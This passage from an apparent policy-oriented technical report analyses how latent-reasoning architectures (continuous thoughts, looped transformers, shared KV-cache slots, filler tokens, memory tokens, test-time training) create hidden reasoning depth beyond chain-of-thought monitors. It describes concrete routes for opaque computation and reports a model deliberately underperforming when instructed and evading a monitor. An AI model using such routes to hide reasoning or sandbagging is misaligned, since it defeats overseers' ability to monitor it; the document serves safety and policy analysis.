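Later tests cast doubt on this. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing the continuous thoughts while the model was working barely affected its behavior, whereas similar changes to written reasoning altered behavior in up to half of cases in one Llama model. The paper concludes that the thoughts work as placeholders, and that the gains may come from shortcuts the model learned in training. Insensitivity to small changes is weak evidence by itself, because they would also have little effect on a stable computation. Still, Coconut's results don't prove long hidden reasoning, because the trained model may hardly have used the enormous depth that the design permits.

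### The full-bandwidth transformer

Coconut replaces text with hidden states. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the text and add the hidden state to it. In their August paper, written largely at Microsoft, the model samples a token as usual. It then combines that token with the hidden state from which it was sampled, and the combination becomes the next input:

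$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here *h*ₜ₋₁ is the last layer's previous hidden state, *e*ₜ is the list of numbers that represents the sampled token, and *W*ᴴ and *W*ᴳ are learned matrices. The function σ turns the token's part into factors between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the hidden state by these factors entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token only scales its entries. These operations add less than 1 percent to the computation per token.

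Each input depends on the previous output, so training would normally have to go token by token. Wang and colleagues avoid this by running the whole text through the model in parallel, shifting the resulting hidden states one place to the right, combining them with the tokens and running the text again. Most of the training uses a single ordinary pass. When the rest used only two passes, the feedback became unstable over longer chains. Running a third pass on 3 percent of the batches fixed this, and the model then stayed stable through 1,000 passes.

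They trained models with 1 billion parameters. The scores below are percentages, measured after instruction tuning, for models whose main training used 400 billion tokens. The scores in the feedback columns all come from the same weights.

| Test | Standard transformer | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 68.39 | 68.08 | 70.74 | 73.09 |
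| MATH-500 (math) | 46.40 | 45.40 | 49.00 | 48.80 |
| HumanEval (code) | 44.85 | 45.69 | 46.35 | 48.77 |
| MBPP (code) | 40.28 | 40.23 | 41.36 | 42.34 |

The fairest comparison is between the same model with feedback on and off, because the extra passes made its main training take about one and a half times as much compute as the standard model's. Turning feedback on raised its scores on all four tests by 0.7 to 3.6 points. On three of them, the best setting also beat a standard transformer trained on a trillion tokens. Before instruction tuning, the model often wrote shorter reasoning with feedback on, as one would expect if some of the reasoning had moved out of the text. The effect was weaker after tuning, perhaps because the tuning examples contained fully written reasoning.

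### Why the visible text does not limit the hidden depth

A full-bandwidth transformer writes an ordinary chain of thought, and an overseer can read every token. But information can also travel from the top layer through the combined input to the bottom layer, and nothing on that path is readable. The tokens don't end this hidden path because it doesn't go through them. The model has 24 layers, so after 1,000 tokens information can have passed through 24,000 layers without becoming text. Redwood Research therefore counts the depth as it does for Coconut, whether or not the model writes tokens at the same time.

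Wang and colleagues' claim that their method doesn't change the asymptotic serial depth of generating text could mislead a regulator. They mean the total depth, including paths through the written tokens, which is proportional to layers times tokens in any transformer. Their method does change how much of that depth is opaque. They acknowledge this at the end of the paper, where they say the feedback makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder and suggest probes that read the hidden states.

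Another of their experiments supports a better objection. They took four solutions that the model had written with feedback on, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct its stored keys and values from the text alone. Three parallel passes came within about 1.2 percent of the original values and led to the same choice of next token 99.88 percent of the time. After four passes, the remaining error was close to what rounding alone produces. On these texts, a circuit only three or four forward passes deep can therefore almost reproduce the result of an average of 420 sequential passes.

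The answer here is similar to the one for DEER. The result suggests that these particular models make little use of long hidden chains, which is unsurprising because training with three passes trains the model to use feedback across only two tokens. The design sets no such limit. If a company rewarded a larger model for solving hard problems with feedback on, that model might learn to use the whole chain, and no one could tell from the architecture. A rule that applies before training therefore has to use the high figure, since the low one describes only four math solutions by a small model.

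### Blended and invented tokens

Some methods stay closer to text. Soft Thinking feeds the model a blend of candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the single token it would have written. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) adds new tokens that start with no meaning. During part of training, the model can see a written solution while it produces these tokens, but its answer can draw only on the prompt and the new tokens, so they have to carry whatever the answer needs from the solution. The method used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens with comparable performance on math, instruction following and questions that combine several facts. It doesn't change the layers, and it works on models that have already finished their ordinary training. Redwood Research counts each step of both methods as one full forward pass, as it does for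 Coconut.

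## Looped transformers: Huginn, Loopie and OpenAI's Astra

In Coconut, the hidden chain grows for as long as the model reasons without writing tokens. A looped transformer instead runs some of its layers several times on one token, writes the token and moves on. The number of layers in the loop and the number of loops together limit the hidden computation per token. After reports that OpenAI's Astra uses this design, researchers argued publicly about whether that limit is enough.

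### Huginn: eight layers that work like 132

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe Huginn, an open model with 3.5 billion parameters that they trained on about 800 billion tokens. Two opening layers convert the text into internal numbers, a block of four layers processes these numbers repeatedly, and two closing layers turn the result into a prediction:

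$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

*P* stands for the opening layers, *R* for the repeated block, *C* for the closing layers and *r* for the number of loops. The initial state *s*₀ is random noise. Each loop receives both the latest state and the output of the opening layers, which helps the state settle on the same result from any starting point.

With *r* loops, Huginn is 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers deep, or 132 layers for 32 loops and 260 for 64. The four looped layers have about 1.5 billion parameters, so 128 separate layers of the same size would need about 48 billion. Sharing the weights saves nearly all of those parameters, but the calculation is just as deep.

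During training, the researchers picked a random number of loops for each batch, with an average of 32, so that the finished model would work with many different loop counts. Its scores on two sets of science questions, where random guessing would get 25 percent, rise with the number of loops.

| Loops | ARC, easy set | ARC, challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.89 | 24.06 |
| 4 | 57.19 | 22.95 |
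| 8 | 66.07 | 32.50 |
| 16 | 68.43 | 34.38 |
| 32 | 69.91 | 38.23 |

On grade-school math problems with written reasoning, Huginn scored 0 percent with one loop and 42 percent with 32 loops. A version with averaged weights reached 47 percent at 64 loops, though the averaging probably accounts for some of that gain. The number of useful loops depends on the task. On the challenge set, performance stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, and after about 32 loops when it contained 25 or more.

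*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on the same kind of math problems but told it not to write out its reasoning. Adding loops never brought its accuracy close to what it achieved with a written chain of thought.

### Later models use fewer loops

ByteDance and several universities built the Ouro models, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. The models run their whole stack of layers four times and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The 1.4-billion-parameter version scored 82.4 percent on a set of competition math problems, compared with 59.6 for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary transformer with nearly three times as many parameters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen3-4B scored higher, at 73.2 to Ouro's 67.4.

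These comparisons favor looped models, because four loops take about four times as much computation as one. Gao, Chen and colleagues argue in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) that an Ouro model with 2.6 billion parameters should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion. Their own model, Loopie, came out in July 2026 with 20 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active per token. It uses only two loops and runs each layer twice before moving to the next, in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, while Huginn and Ouro run the whole block before repeating it. The order doesn't change how many layers run one after another.

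Gao and colleagues compared Loopie with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model that took the same time to train. Loopie fell behind at first, but it overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the test ended at 800 billion. Its advantage came partly from using hardware more efficiently. A model with fewer stored layers needs less memory during training, so each chip can process larger batches, and Gao and colleagues used the time saved to make Loopie bigger. Loopie runs its 27 layers twice, for a depth of 54, while the ordinary model has 48 layers. A developer can therefore adopt looping to save money and end up with a model only one-eighth deeper than an ordinary one.

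*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) counts layers the same way, giving 96 for the smaller Ouro model and 132 for Huginn. The last column below shows NLS depth from Redwood Research's approximate formula, using the longest context in each model's training.

| Model | Stored layers | Loops | Layers in a row | Rough NLS depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loopie-20B | 27 | 2 | 54 | 4,400 |
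| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | 4 | 96 | 7,400 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 | 14,800 |
| Huginn | 8 | 32 | 132 | 10,700 |
| Huginn | 8 | 64 | 260 | 21,100 |

The larger Ouro model is deeper with four loops than Huginn is with 32, so a cap on the number of loops would rank these designs incorrectly. Huginn's depth also varies with the number of loops, and anyone who downloads the model can choose 32 or 64. Its depth is below the 17,000 that Redwood gives as the ceiling for open models that reason in text when it runs 32 loops, and above that ceiling when it runs 64.

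### Why developers don't simply add loops

High loop counts make training unstable. Geiping and colleagues failed twice before their successful run. In the first attempt, each loop mixed the tokens further until the model had the same internal state for every token. In the second, the block learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so the model predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. Zhu and colleagues started Ouro with eight loops and cut the number to four after jumps in the training error. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) tests a small six-layer model, which learned less well with nine loops than with six and stopped improving early with 12.

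*Loop-μP* (2026) attributes the instability to the loops' shared weights, which make their contributions to the running list of numbers add up in the same direction. In an ordinary transformer, different layers push the list in different directions. Dividing each contribution by the number of loops kept training stable with up to eight loops and 384 layers in a row. The modified design in the six-layer experiments also trained stably with 12 loops. Instability is thus an engineering problem with partial remedies.

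Diminishing returns may be a more lasting obstacle. *Closing the Loop* (2026) found that the last four loops of an eight-loop run changed the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats or less. Gao and colleagues found that the second loop brings the largest benefit, and that separate layers increasingly outperform extra loops as the number of layer runs grows. They say more loops may still make sense where computing power is plentiful at the time of use, or for studying recurrent reasoning.

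Other experiments show more benefit from looping. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares a looped model with an ordinary one about twice its size, at equal training compute. With four or five loops, the looped model matched the larger one on reasoning tests but did worse overall. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), a ten-layer model's depth rises from 10 to 60 at nearly constant computation, because each layer uses fewer experts as the number of loops grows. The amount of computation required may therefore not always limit depth.

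### What extra loops let a model compute

A transformer with a fixed number of loops has constant depth and stays within TC0, but this may not hold if the number of loops can grow with the length of the text. In the problem of five shuffled objects, every round of merging performs the same operation, so a single repeated block could do one round per loop. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve such tracking problems if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, even when the added layers are repeats. They proved the same for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, a problem that probably also lies outside TC0.

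Zhu and colleagues cite work by Saunshi and others in which looped transformers matched much deeper ordinary models on reasoning tasks. In their own tests, looping left a model's capacity to store facts at about 2 bits per parameter but made it much better at combining facts. Extra loops therefore mainly improve multi-step reasoning, the ability a ban on latent reasoning is meant to limit.

### The Astra dispute

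The dispute began on September 1, 2026, with The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. As Hashim recounts, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development told the publication that the model uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), The Information also reported that OpenAI's use of the technique would be limited and that the chain of thought should remain readable.

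Safety researchers reacted within hours. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he worried that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence and destroy chain-of-thought monitoring. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

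Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the computation graph depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He promised to share more about the architecture later. He also said that monitoring the chain of thought could become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on changes to the architecture.

OpenAI itself stated the factor of two, but the claim that Astra loops comes from the anonymous source. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny that claim. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming it. Neither these statements nor the part of Astra's system card on data and training gives the number of loops.

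The factor of two is also hard to turn into a number of layers because OpenAI has never said how many layers GPT-4 has. Astral Codex Ten uses 120 for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra, but only as illustrative guesses. If Pachocki's figure is right, though, Astra's depth is unremarkable. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and if depth grew 22 percent a year, which is Redwood's forecast for ordinary growth, it would have doubled by September 2026 without any looping.

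### Is looping 32 layers twice any worse than having 64?

OpenAI's defenders argue that 32 layers looped twice are no more dangerous than 64 layers run once. The argument is sound for a single forward pass, because a 64-layer model made of two identical copies of the 32 layers would compute exactly the same function. A 64-layer model could also use different weights in its second half, which would let it compute functions the looped model can't. A rule that allowed the 64-layer model but banned the looped one would therefore ban the weaker design.

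The comparison leaves out how easily a developer can deepen each model later. Doubling the depth of an ordinary model requires adding layers and training them, which makes every training step slower and more expensive. A developer can deepen a looped model by changing one setting, the number of loops, perhaps followed by some further training. A company could train at a low loop count and increase it when a competitor pulled ahead, as Shlegeris feared.

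It's less clear how far this would work. Huginn ran well with 64 loops, but this was hardly beyond its training, since about one in 20 draws from the formula Geiping and colleagues used to pick loop counts would exceed 64. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* reports that another model designed to loop raised its average score from 36.6 to 46.9 when it was run with five loops instead of one. Neither result shows that a model trained with two or three loops would benefit from 50.

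Astral Codex Ten adds an economic reason to limit looping. With a fixed amount of computation, each additional loop leaves less for written tokens, so at some point another loop helps less than another line of reasoning. That point could move as methods improve, so a limit on depth in actual use would protect monitoring only if it also applied to later changes in the loop count. An outsider would need to know the loop counts the developer used in training as well as the one in the released product.

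### What OpenAI found when it tested Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after the first report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Most of the decrease comes from shorter, sometimes empty, chains of thought that leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When Astra's chains of thought are longer, most of the difference from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, disappears, except in a few tests.

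Astra is also much better than Sol at controlling what it writes while it reasons. OpenAI told models to follow arbitrary rules in their chains of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent. Testers also told the models to answer questions about dangerous subjects badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught Astra less than 11 percent of the time and Sol nearly every time.

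Some findings are more reassuring. OpenAI gave Astra secret math problems to solve while it worked on software, choosing problems that normally took the model 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. A monitor that could see Astra's reasoning and actions detected the extra work every time. Astra apparently can't hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so OpenAI thinks evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need no written reasoning.

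However, the range of those tasks has grown. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra can solve math problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol, though it warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's increased control over its chain of thought. Unlike in earlier models, this control grew especially during reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's statement doesn't cover Astra's increased ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found that the two increases are correlated. If looping made Astra better at unwritten reasoning, it could still have contributed indirectly to the loss of monitorability. The published results cannot settle this because they don't include a version of Astra without the reported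 loops.

### When loops share a cache

The argument about 32 and 64 layers assumes that hidden computation starts afresh with every token. That depends on what the model keeps in its KV cache. In a standard looped transformer, each loop has its own keys and values, so the third loop on one token reads what the third loop stored for earlier tokens. Information can move to later tokens or later loops, but never from a later loop back to an earlier one, so the depth limit for one token also applies to the whole text.

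This takes a lot of memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that the cache grows in proportion to the number of loops. With 32 loops, Huginn stores keys and values for 132 layers instead of eight. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues tried giving each token a fixed number of cache slots, which the loops reuse in turn. With only four slots, Huginn scored 5.86 on a conversation test, against 5.63 for the standard version, so the smaller cache did not seem to hurt performance.

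But reusing slots opens a path from late loops back to early ones. Suppose that a model has ten loops and five slots. Loops 1 to 5 fill the slots, and loops 6 to 10 then overwrite them, so loop 6 replaces what loop 1 stored. When the model starts on the next token, its first loop looks in slot 1 and finds the work of loop 6. The chain can then continue as follows:

1. On the first token, a result passes through loops 1 to 6, and loop 6 stores it in slot 1.
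2. On the second token, loop 1 reads slot 1, works on the result and passes it up to loop 6, which stores it in slot 1 again.
3. On the third token, loop 1 reads slot 1, and so on.

Each token lengthens the hidden chain by five loops. If the repeated block has four layers, as in Huginn, that adds 20 layers per token, or about 20,000 layers after 1,000 tokens. The model still never runs more than 44 layers on any token. With 32 loops and four slots, the first loop would read what loop 29 had stored for earlier tokens, and each token would add 112 layers. The visible tokens could be meaningless filler, because the cache passes the results from one token to the next.

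Geiping and colleagues note that reading the later loops of earlier tokens makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. They also tried starting each token from the final state of the previous token instead of random noise, which saved one or two loops and creates a similar path. Coconut uses the same kind of feedback. The order of the loops also affects the depth. If a model like Loopie shared one slot between the two runs of each layer, information could pass only from a layer's second run back to its own first run, so the chain would grow by about one layer per token, as in a nonlinear recurrent layer.

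Nothing public shows that Astra shares a cache in this way. Pachocki didn't say whether he measured depth for one token or along the longest hidden path through a whole text, and only the second measure would rule out cache sharing. Huginn was trained without cache sharing, so it wasn't trained to use this path for long reasoning. But reinforcement learning on text generated with shared cache slots could teach a model to do so.

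The design would be easy to check, because the developer would only have to say whether any loop reads keys or values that a later loop stored for an earlier token. If none does, the cap on loops per token also caps hidden depth over the whole text.

### LatentMathBench

LatentMathBench tests whether Astra can carry out long calculations without writing out the steps. Each problem gives starting values for a few variables and a list of updates, such as "b = b − d" followed by "d = a + 1". The prompt instructs the model to work out the intermediate results while it reads and then give only the final value of one variable. The benchmark's designer checked that the models produced no reasoning tokens, and measured how many updates each model could handle before its success rate fell to 50 percent.

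Astra handled about four times as many updates as the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and about seven times as many as GPT-4. This looks surprising if Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. The designer then found a flaw in the test. Astra could predict the answers to some long but simple problems statistically, without doing all the steps, because multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others.

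Two corrected versions removed the most obvious tricks. One uses only swaps between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and XOR, a bit-by-bit comparison, so any final value remains possible. All models did worse on both, and Astra's lead shrank to about threefold.

Even the corrected tests don't measure serial depth directly. A model can merge swaps in pairs, as in the problem of five shuffled objects, so 1,000 swaps need only ten rounds. The original problems also have fewer sequential steps than they seem to. In a sample problem with 20 updates, the longest chain leading to the answer has eight, because several updates don't affect the answer and others can be done at the same time. The version with a single variable and XOR is probably the best test of purely serial calculation, since each update changes the result of the one before and mixing XOR with addition makes merging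 harder.

The threefold lead has several possible explanations. Astra might share its cache across loops, or it might have learned to use an ordinary number of layers better. The first explanation faces a practical objection. All the calculations in LatentMathBench are in the prompt, and AI companies normally process prompt tokens in parallel. A model whose first loop needed results from the previous token's sixth loop would have to read its prompt token by token, which would be much slower. The results do show that a figure for a model's depth is a poor guide to how much it can work out without writing.

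### Reading the loops

Looped models seem to let monitors inspect the computation between loops. After each loop, a monitor can pass the current state through the model's output layers and see which token the model would produce at that point. If the loops contained a silent chain of thought, this might make it readable.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tried this on eight prompts and measured how often the decoded token matched the model's final output. For Huginn, it matched at 15 to 25 percent of positions throughout the loops. For Ouro, it matched at 64 to 71 percent of positions at the end of a loop, but only 1 to 7 percent in the middle of one. An ordinary Qwen model never exceeded 9 percent in its middle layers. The difference comes from training. Ouro is trained to predict the next token after every loop, and Huginn is trained to produce its output after a random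 number of loops, so both learn to keep their states close to possible outputs.

A state that resembles a possible output may not reveal the steps that led to it. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* decoded Huginn's loops on arithmetic problems and found little evidence of a structured sequence of intermediate results, though it didn't rule one out. Geiping and colleagues saw Huginn's states move in orbits when prompts required numerical reasoning, a pattern with no obvious translation into words. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) cautions that finding an intermediate result in a model's state does not prove that the model uses it in later steps.

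Detectors trained on the loops can also mislead by picking up information that was already in the input. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a tiny looped model on a task whose input leaked information about the reward. Detectors at every loop identified the relevant cases perfectly, but detectors that saw only the input did equally well, so the loops had added no information. Fatima expects that reading the loops could help with other kinds of exploits, but recommends always comparing such detectors with one that sees only the input.

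Decoding also leaves the opaque depth unchanged, because the decoded token goes only to the monitor, while the model passes its full list of numbers to the next loop. The readout would count as an interpretable bottleneck only if the next loop received nothing but the token, and the model would then be writing a chain of thought.

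## Memory tokens, stored activations and weights updated during use

When loops share a cache, a hidden chain grows through both the model's layers and what it stores. Developers use the word "memory" for at least four kinds of storage. Extra tokens without content let a model do more computation in parallel. Recurrent memory tokens carry results from one stretch of text to the next. Memory banks keep activations after a conversation ends, and some methods store what a model has read by changing its weights during use. Storage adds depth only if it lets results from late layers return to earlier ones.

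### Filler and pause tokens

A filler or pause token is a token with no content, such as a dot, placed between the question and the answer. The model runs all its layers on every dot, and later tokens can read the results through the KV cache. But those results can only move up through the layers. The dot carries nothing back to the first layer, because it is the same whatever the model has computed. Adding more dots therefore doesn't make the hidden chain longer than one forward pass.

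*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small models can use the extra room that dots provide for computation. The models were given lists of short digit strings and had to determine whether any three strings add up to zero in every position, with sums wrapping around at 10. Twelve strings form 220 triples but only 66 pairs. Each dot can add up one pair, all in the same layer, and the next layer can then check whether a third string completes any pair. A four-layer model solved the problem perfectly with dots and failed without them, even after five times as many training steps.

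The models were slow to learn this. They needed training examples with written solutions that split the problem into independent pairs. They did not learn to use the dots from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as steps in human reasoning usually do.

Theoretical results support the view that filler tokens add width to a computation, not length. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with any reasonable number of filler tokens stays within TC0. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, prove that enough pause tokens let transformers solve every problem in TC0 if their numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. They also prove that, at fixed precision, a transformer with any given number of layers can't solve some problems with any reasonable number of pause tokens, but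 could solve them with more layers.

Early commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, but newer ones benefit from it without special training. Ryan Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent on questions that chain three facts. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found similar gains in two large open models. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, its accuracy rose only from 21 to 24 percent. Filler placed before the question didn't help.

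Parallel work helps even though the equations have to be solved in order. Brauer and colleagues tracked where the intermediate values appeared inside DeepSeek V3. With dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over many positions. With a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Apparently, the chain of equations was short enough to fit into the layers, and the dots gave the model more places to carry out each step. A problem with more steps than layers would still not fit.

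These gains are also uneven. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler helped the open model Qwen3-235B count variables but did not help it do arithmetic. On multiplication, some word-based fillers pushed accuracy close to zero. No filler matched a written chain of thought.

Filler is still a problem for anyone who monitors a model by its text. When told not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 could write the filler itself, and 25 counting tokens of its own raised its score on the equations from 28.7 to 45.8 percent. A reader of that output sees only numbers in order. An automatic method that read hidden states recovered 82 to 94 percent of the intermediate values in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, although the tasks had unusually clear steps. A limit on depth would not prevent this use of filler, and a rule about architecture probably could not either, since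 any text can serve as filler.

### Memory tokens that pass from segment to segment

The term "memory token" covers more than one mechanism. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) traces the term to a 2020 design that put a few learned vectors before the input, where all the other tokens could read them. Those vectors work much like filler tokens, within a single pass. The same paper uses memory tokens inside a loop over depth, where they carry results from one iteration to the next.

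The Recurrent Memory Transformer uses them to connect separate passes. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, cut a long text into segments and add the same memory vectors at both ends of each one:

$$[\,\cdot\,,\ \cdot\,,\ M_{s+1}] = \mathrm{Transformer}([M_s,\ X_s,\ M_s])$$

*X*ₛ is the text of segment *s* and *M*ₛ is the memory. The text reads from the copy of the memory at the front, and the copy at the end collects information from the whole segment. The last layer's output for the end copy enters the first layer as the memory for the next segment. A hidden path can therefore go from the top of the network back to the bottom once per segment.

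Suppose that Gemma 3 1B, with its 26 layers, worked this way on 64 segments of 512 tokens each, memory included. A result could pass through 64 × 26 = 1,664 layers in a row. One pass over 512 tokens has a depth of 4,442 by DeepMind's method, so the whole chain has

$$64 \times 4{,}442 = 284{,}288$$

levels. The unmodified model can read all 32,768 tokens at once with a depth of 4,490. The text of every segment is visible, but this doesn't shorten the chain, because the memory goes around the text. And the chain forms while the model reads its prompt, before it has written a word. Segments twice as long would halve the depth, so an inspector would need to know the segment length as well as the design.

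Two similar designs avoid multiplying the number of segments by the number of layers. Transformer-XL, an older model, also works in segments, but it stores each layer's results and lets only higher layers read them, as an ordinary KV cache does. The Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer, a later variant of the Recurrent Memory Transformer, gives each layer its own memory, which passes only to the same layer in the next segment. Sivtsov, Rodkin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagonal Batching Unlocks Parallelism in Recurrent Memory Transformers for Long Contexts*, show that the number of steps in the longest path is then the number of segments plus the number of layers, minus one. For 64 segments and 26 layers, this is 89 steps instead of 1,664.

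They used this property to process many segments at once, which made a 1-billion-parameter model 3.3 times as fast as an ordinary transformer on 131,072 tokens. The original design doesn't allow this, because a segment can't start until the previous one has passed through the last layer. According to Sivtsov and colleagues, the variant also maintains its quality on texts of up to 50 million tokens. A developer who only wants long memory would therefore lose little by choosing the shallower design.

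There is little evidence that recurrent memory tokens support long hidden reasoning. In one of the original experiments, the model had to copy a text, and the text and its copies totalled 360 tokens. It still copied perfectly as the researchers split those tokens into more segments, while Transformer-XL got worse. This tests recall rather than reasoning, and training ran gradients back through at most four earlier segments. But because those gradients pass through the memory, training pushes the memory vectors toward whatever helps the next segment and does nothing to make them readable.

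### Activations kept between conversations

In the Recurrent Memory Transformer, the length of the text limits the number of steps. A memory that outlasts the conversation removes that limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a model that reads stored activations, does more hidden processing and writes the result back. Each stored item may depend on earlier ones, so the hidden processing behind an item can grow for as long as people use the model. No formula based only on the number of layers, the length of the text and the width of the model can limit this growth, because all three are fixed.

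If Gemma 3 1B saved last-layer activations in such a store and fed them to its first layer in the next conversation, 1,000 conversations would allow a depth of about 4.5 million, the same as 1,000 continuous thoughts. One could set a limit by counting uses of the model or writes to the memory, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect such limits to be too high to reassure anyone. Redwood Research also counts the longest chain of opaque memories. It finds these memories concerning, though somewhat less so than continuous thoughts because the loop is slower.

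Memories written as text add nothing to the depth under either definition. If an assistant notes that a customer wants deliveries on Tuesdays and reads the note a month later, only text carries over to the later conversation, so the depth count restarts. Redwood Research treats a written summary the same way when it replaces an overlong context. A monitor can read the note, though it may be incomplete or misleading.

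Some stored activations are not opaque in this sense. *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes keeping the KV cache of every session next to its text and reloading it when the user asks about that session. Each layer reads only its own part of the cache, so information still can't move from higher layers to lower ones. The text remains the official record, and the cache only saves the model from rereading it. At 30,000 tokens a day, one user's caches would take up between 0.34 and 3.6 terabytes a year, compared with about 49 megabytes for the text.

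*Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, counts a KV cache as long-term memory once a system stores it and reuses it across sessions. A ban that used this definition would cover both *KV-LTM*, whose depth is that of one pass over a longer text, and a memory whose depth has no limit. The two differ in whether anything in the store depends on the output of a higher layer than the one that later reads it. Researchers are working toward the second kind. *The Latent Space* (2026), another survey, describes work on stores of continuous vectors that persist when the context is reset and that the model updates selectively.

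### Small memories inside a layer

A model can also store information in its weights as it reads. Test-time training does this by updating some of the weights, using the text as training data. The effect on depth depends mostly on which weights change.

In a test-time-training layer, the memory is a small network inside the layer, which stores associations between keys and values. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, describe the basic form. For each token, the layer measures how badly the small network *g*, with weights *W*, predicts the token's value from its key:

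$$\ell_t(W) = \lVert g(k_t; W) - v_t \rVert^2$$

It then changes *W* a little to reduce the error. If *g* simply multiplies the key by a matrix, a step of size η gives

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - 2\eta\,(W_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

which is the delta rule with β = 2η. If the layer instead works out every correction from its starting weights, and these are zero, then the term *W*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ disappears. Each token adds 2η*v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ to the memory, and the result is linear attention. So a layer that trains itself during use can be mathematically identical to one that a parallel scan handles in a few rounds. A rule against "changing weights during use" would forbid it under one description and allow it under the other.

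The updates can no longer be merged when *g* contains a nonlinear function and each correction starts from the latest weights. Most test-time-training layers use a small multilayer network for *g*. Tandon and colleagues place Titans in the same family, since its core is also a memory that learns to predict values from keys. Such a layer works like a nonlinear recurrent layer, so a hidden path can go up a layer or on to the next update, but never down a layer. It usually processes tokens in batches. With one update per 1,024 tokens, a text of 131,072 tokens has only 128 sequential updates.

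### TTT-E2E and dynamic evaluation

TTT-E2E, which Tandon and colleagues introduced in December 2025, changes ordinary layers of the network during use. The model is a transformer whose attention covers only about the latest 8,000 tokens. After every batch of about 1,000 tokens, it backpropagates its prediction error from the final output through the last quarter of its layers and updates the weights of their feed-forward networks. When the model generates text, it also trains on its own tokens once they fill a batch.

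These corrections open a path from the top of the network to a lower layer. In a 24-layer version, the last six layers change. A result computed at layer 24 can affect the correction to layer 19, and layer 19 then processes the next batch with its new weights. Each update adds six layers to the path on the way down and six on the way up. The path doesn't reach the first 18 layers because their weights never change.

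Dynamic evaluation, an older and simpler method, can change all the weights. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017), Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues split a text into short segments and trained an already trained model a little more after each one. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, this reduced the perplexity of their best model from 66.1 to 44.3. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) applied the method to Transformer-XL. On a transformer with 24 layers, each update would add a backward pass down through 24 layers and a forward pass up through 24.

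The table gives rough counts for a 24-layer model processing 131,072 tokens, with one update per 1,024 tokens. Each downward pass through a layer counts as another layer.

| What changes during use | Added per update | Layers in a row |
|---|---|---|
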